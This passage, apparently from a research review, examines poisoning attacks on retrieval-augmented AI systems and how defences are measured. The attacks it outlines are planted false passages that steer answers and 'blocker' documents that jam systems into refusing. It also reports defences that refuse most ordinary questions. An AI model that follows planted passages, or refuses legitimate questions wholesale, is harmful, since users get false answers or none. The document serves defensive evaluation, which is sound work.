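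The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. With a 5% false-alarm rate per passage, about 23% of ordinary questions with five passages would raise at least one alarm, if the errors are independent. Refusing all those questions, or sending them to a person, would make most systems unusable. Dropping the flagged passage does much less harm when other passages contain the same answer, but otherwise the system loses the answer.

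A detector can be a useful first step even if most of its alarms are false. In the 0.1% row, it flags about 5,100 passages, including 90 of the 100 poisoned ones, so the system can run a slow check, such as a second search, on only those passages. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 81 poisoned passages and 250 clean ones remain flagged, so about a quarter of the final alarms are real. If both detectors looked for a copied question, their mistakes would not be independent, and the second would add little.

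Poisoned passages are also easier to find when the search starts from a complaint. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which begins when a user reports a wrong answer. It scores the passages most likely to be responsible by how closely they match the question and how strongly they lead the model to the reported answer. It then clusters them into two groups, because the number of planted passages varies too much between attacks for a fixed threshold to work. But users have little reason to complain about a confident answer of "Anne Archer" with a working citation.

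## How to tell whether a defence has restored caution

An operator who can't count on users to report confident errors has to test a defence before relying on it. Most tests report the attack success rate, which falls whenever the system stops answering "Anne Archer", whatever it does instead. It might correctly answer "Tami Lynn", name some third singer or decline to answer. Over a set of target questions, the shares add up to one:

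correct + target answer + other wrong answer + abstained = 1

The attack success rate counts only the attacker's target answers, so it misses other wrong answers. A defence restores caution if it turns wrong answers into right ones or abstentions without making the system decline many ordinary questions.

### Low attack success through refusal

The thesis by He on building guidance reports these outcomes for several defences, including a source filter and an answer check. The source filter drops passages from documents that aren't on an approved list. In the answer check, a separate model compares each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence, and the system withholds the answer if the evidence doesn't confirm it. The table covers 72 targeted questions and 78 untargeted ones, each asked three times.

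| Defence | Attack success rate | Correct | Wrong or incomplete | Refused | Correct, untargeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Source filter | 2% | 86% | 14% | 0% | 92% |
| Answer check | 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% | 15% |
| Both | 0% | 19% | 4% | 77% | 32% |

With both defences on, the system refuses most questions, including most of those that nobody attacked, so its perfect result on attack success rate is misleading. The answer check didn't detect the poison. In the main experiment, it withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them, and it never flagged an answer as contradicted by the evidence.

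The source filter did much better, but it doesn't judge content, so it should also block genuine new documents. He tested this with a real amendment that was missing from the approved list, and the system still answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment. This happened because the system builds a graph of facts from its documents, and the amendment's wording reached the model through the graph's summaries, which the filter doesn't check. Some of the poison got through the same way.

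### Four answers to each question

A defence can also cause errors. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this by saving four answers to each question, with and without poison, and in each case with and without the defence. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and used PoisonedRAG passages as the poison and Llama-3-8B as the main model.

The table shows how many of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the target answer in a test of TrustRAG, which filters passages and compares the rest with the model's memory.

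| Collection | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage per question | 60 | 60 |

The unchanged total of 60 hides 40 changes. TrustRAG removed the target answer from 20 responses (prevented) and added it to 20 others (introduced). The net reduction is

N = prevented − introduced = 20 − 20 = 0

A report that counted only the prevented cases would credit TrustRAG with stopping a third of the successful attacks.

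Comparing each poisoned result with its clean baseline can mislead too. When the collection was poisoned, there were 60 target answers both with and without TrustRAG. When it was clean, there were 29 with TrustRAG and 17 without. The increase from poisoning is therefore 12 answers smaller with TrustRAG (31 rather than 43), but only because TrustRAG gave more target answers when the collection was clean. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting all the underlying counts.

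### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

These counts come from string matching, so a reply that mentions the target answer only to reject it still counts as a successful attack. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented cases but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14 introduced cases, TrustRAG's response mentioned the target answer while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence.

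GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response endorsed the target answer. The table gives the number of responses out of 100, with one planted passage per question. The caution prompt tells the model to be careful about unreliable evidence. The RobustRAG row is for the keyword method, which answers from each passage separately.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
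|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Caution prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG goes from having no net effect to being clearly the best defence when the scoring method changes. The caution prompt does worse than no defence under either method, and the harm looks larger with the judge's labels. A builder therefore can't assume that such a prompt makes a model more cautious, though the experiment doesn't show why it did worse.

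The judge marked another 9 to 13 responses in each condition as uncertain. In a separate check of 100 responses, it gave a definite answer about endorsement in 69 cases and agreed with people on 64 of them. It was uncertain about another 26. The check deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement may be higher on ordinary ones. Even if every uncertain TrustRAG response on HotpotQA endorsed the target answer, the total would be 21, well below the 35 without a defence.

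It is less clear whether TrustRAG also kept its answers useful. The judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's responses to 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct. Responses to the ordinary questions were often long, with a median of about 170 words. A response that discusses several possibilities at length may avoid endorsing a falsehood without giving the user an answer. Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common test system, so these results may not apply to the original versions.

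String matching can also miss successful attacks. One test used planted notices of a fabricated 2026 amendment to a building rule. In one case, the system gave the true minimum stair width of 800 mm, then said that the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. All 18 answers repeated the fabricated value as current, so a builder following any of them would have used the wrong figure. The scoring method counted none of them as successful attacks, and marked ten as correct, because they still contained the true value.

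### Testing more than one amount of poison

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieved passages' similarity scores. If a detector raises an alarm, the system abstains. Dahal and Xiong set the threshold so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger an alarm.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, the best detectors caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the target answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of the 96 such responses. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, so a different threshold would not have helped much. The detectors probably failed because five planted passages fill the context and score about the same as each other, whereas a single one scores much higher than the genuine passages around it.

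The result was similar with Mistral-7B as the answering model. A test with only one planted passage would have made these detectors look almost perfect. Even then, each of the 59 cases ended in an abstention, so a user with a legitimate question got no answer.

### Attacks that make the system refuse

Some attackers want the model to refuse to answer. A business might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or a person might want to hide news reports about their past. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) treats attacks that trigger refusals as a separate line of research from attacks that plant false answers.

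In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe "blocker" documents, which make a system refuse a particular question. The system may reply that the context lacks the information, or that answering would be unsafe or misleading. They planted one document per question and counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards.

The retriever returned the blocker more than 97% of the time. Across six open-weight models, two sets of questions and two retrievers, the main version of the attack jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions. The system usually also had four genuine documents in its context, so the attacker didn't need a majority. Retrieving ten documents instead of three cut the jamming rate from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7B.

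These blockers were easy to spot because they contained odd strings of words, with an average perplexity of 291 compared with 16 for genuine documents. Fluent blockers written by GPT-4 avoided this problem but worked less well, jamming between 1% and 53% of questions. Blockers made for one model also rarely worked on another. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blockers jammed at most 13% of questions. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

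Refusal attacks can also work with few planted texts. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) made systems refuse more than 60% of the target questions in many settings while planting fewer than one text per question on average.

Shafran and colleagues point out that refusals are harder to notice than false answers, because models often refuse for ordinary reasons and a refusal contains no claim to check. They also found that Llama-2-7B, which had the best overall trustworthiness score of the models they compared on one benchmark, was the easiest to jam, apparently because it was more cautious.

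### The cost of abstaining at every conflict

Any plausible passage that contradicts the true answer can silence a system that abstains whenever its sources disagree, so an attacker doesn't need a specially designed blocker. When Wang and colleagues instructed Gemma-3-12B to abstain if its sources disagreed, it almost always did.

Vote-based defences have a similar weakness, because a rule that makes false answers much harder to produce can make refusals very easy to cause. In the earlier example, where the vote required a lead of more than four, an attacker had to replace five of the ten passages to make the system answer "Anne Archer", but only one to stop it from answering.

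The system can reduce the damage by explaining why it is abstaining. For example, it can say "My sources disagree about the singer" and link to both, so the user can check them and may find the planted passage. It could also refer the question to a person, but an attacker could then waste reviewers' time by creating conflicts on many questions. Whichever response a builder chooses, tests should include attacks that aim for a refusal as well as those that aim for a false answer.

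### A fuller scorecard

The measures below give a better picture of a defended system:

- **Outcomes.** The shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers, with no attack, with planted false passages and with blockers.
- **Confidence on wrong answers.** This shows whether a threshold or a human reviewer has any chance of catching the remaining errors.
- **Risk at a given coverage.** Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.
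- **False alarms.** The share of ordinary questions on which the defence withholds an answer that would have been right.

To compare risk fairly, one ranks each system's answers by confidence and keeps only the most confident ones until both systems answer the same share of questions:

risk at coverage c = wrong answers among those kept / all answers kept

The next table applies the scorecard to two invented systems tested on the same 100 questions. Their attack success rates are equal, and the ten target answers are counted among the wrong answers under false passages. Confidence and risk are also measured with false passages.

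| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 10% |
| False passages: correct / wrong / abstained | 55 / 15 / 30 | 60 / 35 / 5 |
| No attack: correct / wrong / abstained | 78 / 4 / 18 | 86 / 10 / 4 |
| Blockers: correct / wrong / abstained | 24 / 6 / 70 | 75 / 10 / 15 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 8% | 36% |
| False alarms | 12% | 2% |

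If a paper reported only accuracy and attack success rate, System B would look better, because it is right more often under attack and has the same attack success rate. But System B gives 35 wrong answers, compared with 15 for System A, and it is confident in them. If each system answers only the 50 questions it is most confident about, System A makes 4 errors and System B makes 18, so System B's confidence scores are almost useless for finding its mistakes.

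The better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme with a threshold of 0.8, which deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, System A scores −5 with false passages and System B scores −80. With no attack, A scores 62 and B scores 46. With blockers, A scores 0 and B scores 35. A medical library would probably prefer System A, while a site that summarises reviews may have more to fear from attackers who want to suppress an answer.

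A test needs enough questions to support these comparisons. With 10 successful attacks in 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be about 6% to 17%. Confidence on wrong answers is even harder to measure, because a good defence leaves few wrong answers. Even without a defence, He could compare the wording of only 16 completely wrong answers under poisoning. Of these, 75% sounded strongly assertive, compared with 56% of right answers, but the sample is too small to establish a difference.

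### What current benchmarks report

Researchers usually report two figures, accuracy and attack success rate. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) follows earlier work in using string-matching versions of both as its main measures. Its appendix gives results from a judge model, which show the same overall pattern.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison, RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks, 7 defences and 15 sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini judges the answers. The benchmark also measures how often the retriever returns poisoned passages, and reports misses and false alarms for the defences that detect poison.

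The benchmark includes attacks that aim for a refusal, which allows some useful comparisons. The table shows results for Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini also answering the questions. A language model wrote the passages used as blockers. "Neither" is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: correct / target answer / neither | Blockers: correct / refused / neither |
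|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 62% / 11% | 13% / 87% / 0% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 31% / 26% | 78% / 11% / 11% |
| Astute RAG | 39% / 58% / 3% | 73% / 1% / 26% |
| TrustRAG | 68% / 5% / 27% | 74% / 1% / 25% |

Astute RAG almost eliminated forced refusals but did little against false answers, so testing it against only one kind of attack would have been misleading. TrustRAG did well against both. Yet under PoisonedRAG, 27% of its responses were neither correct nor the target answer, and the benchmark doesn't report how many of these were abstentions. They could all be abstentions, which would make TrustRAG cautious, or all wrong answers, which would mislead users.

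The choice of collection matters as much as the choice of measure. Zhang and colleagues gave each collection more passages containing the right answers. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. The rate for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. A defence tested on a collection with many correct passages could therefore look effective even if it did nothing, which is another reason to test the same questions without the defence.

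Other recent benchmarks use different outcomes. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) ran 52,500 tests on five models with corrupted documents and multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 42.3% right with no documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. Bad retrieval can therefore be worse than none, but accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, come closer to the full set of measures by reporting correct answers, successful attacks and abstentions across 108 system configurations, but they leave out wrong answers that the attacker didn't choose. The thesis reports refusals alongside accuracy and attack success, and notes that none of the defence papers it reviews gives its refusal rate directly. It also measures the model's stated confidence, but only with the defences turned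 off.

Researchers could often add abstentions to existing results with little work by rescoring saved responses. Dahal and Xiong have released software that stores the four answers to each question for this purpose. Rescoring is only reliable if the responses were saved in full. An early version of their test kept only the first line of RobustRAG's final responses, so it found the target answer in 23 out of 100 instead of 60. Token probabilities have to be recorded when the model answers, so for most published tests, researchers can't determine afterwards how confident a defended system was in its remaining errors.
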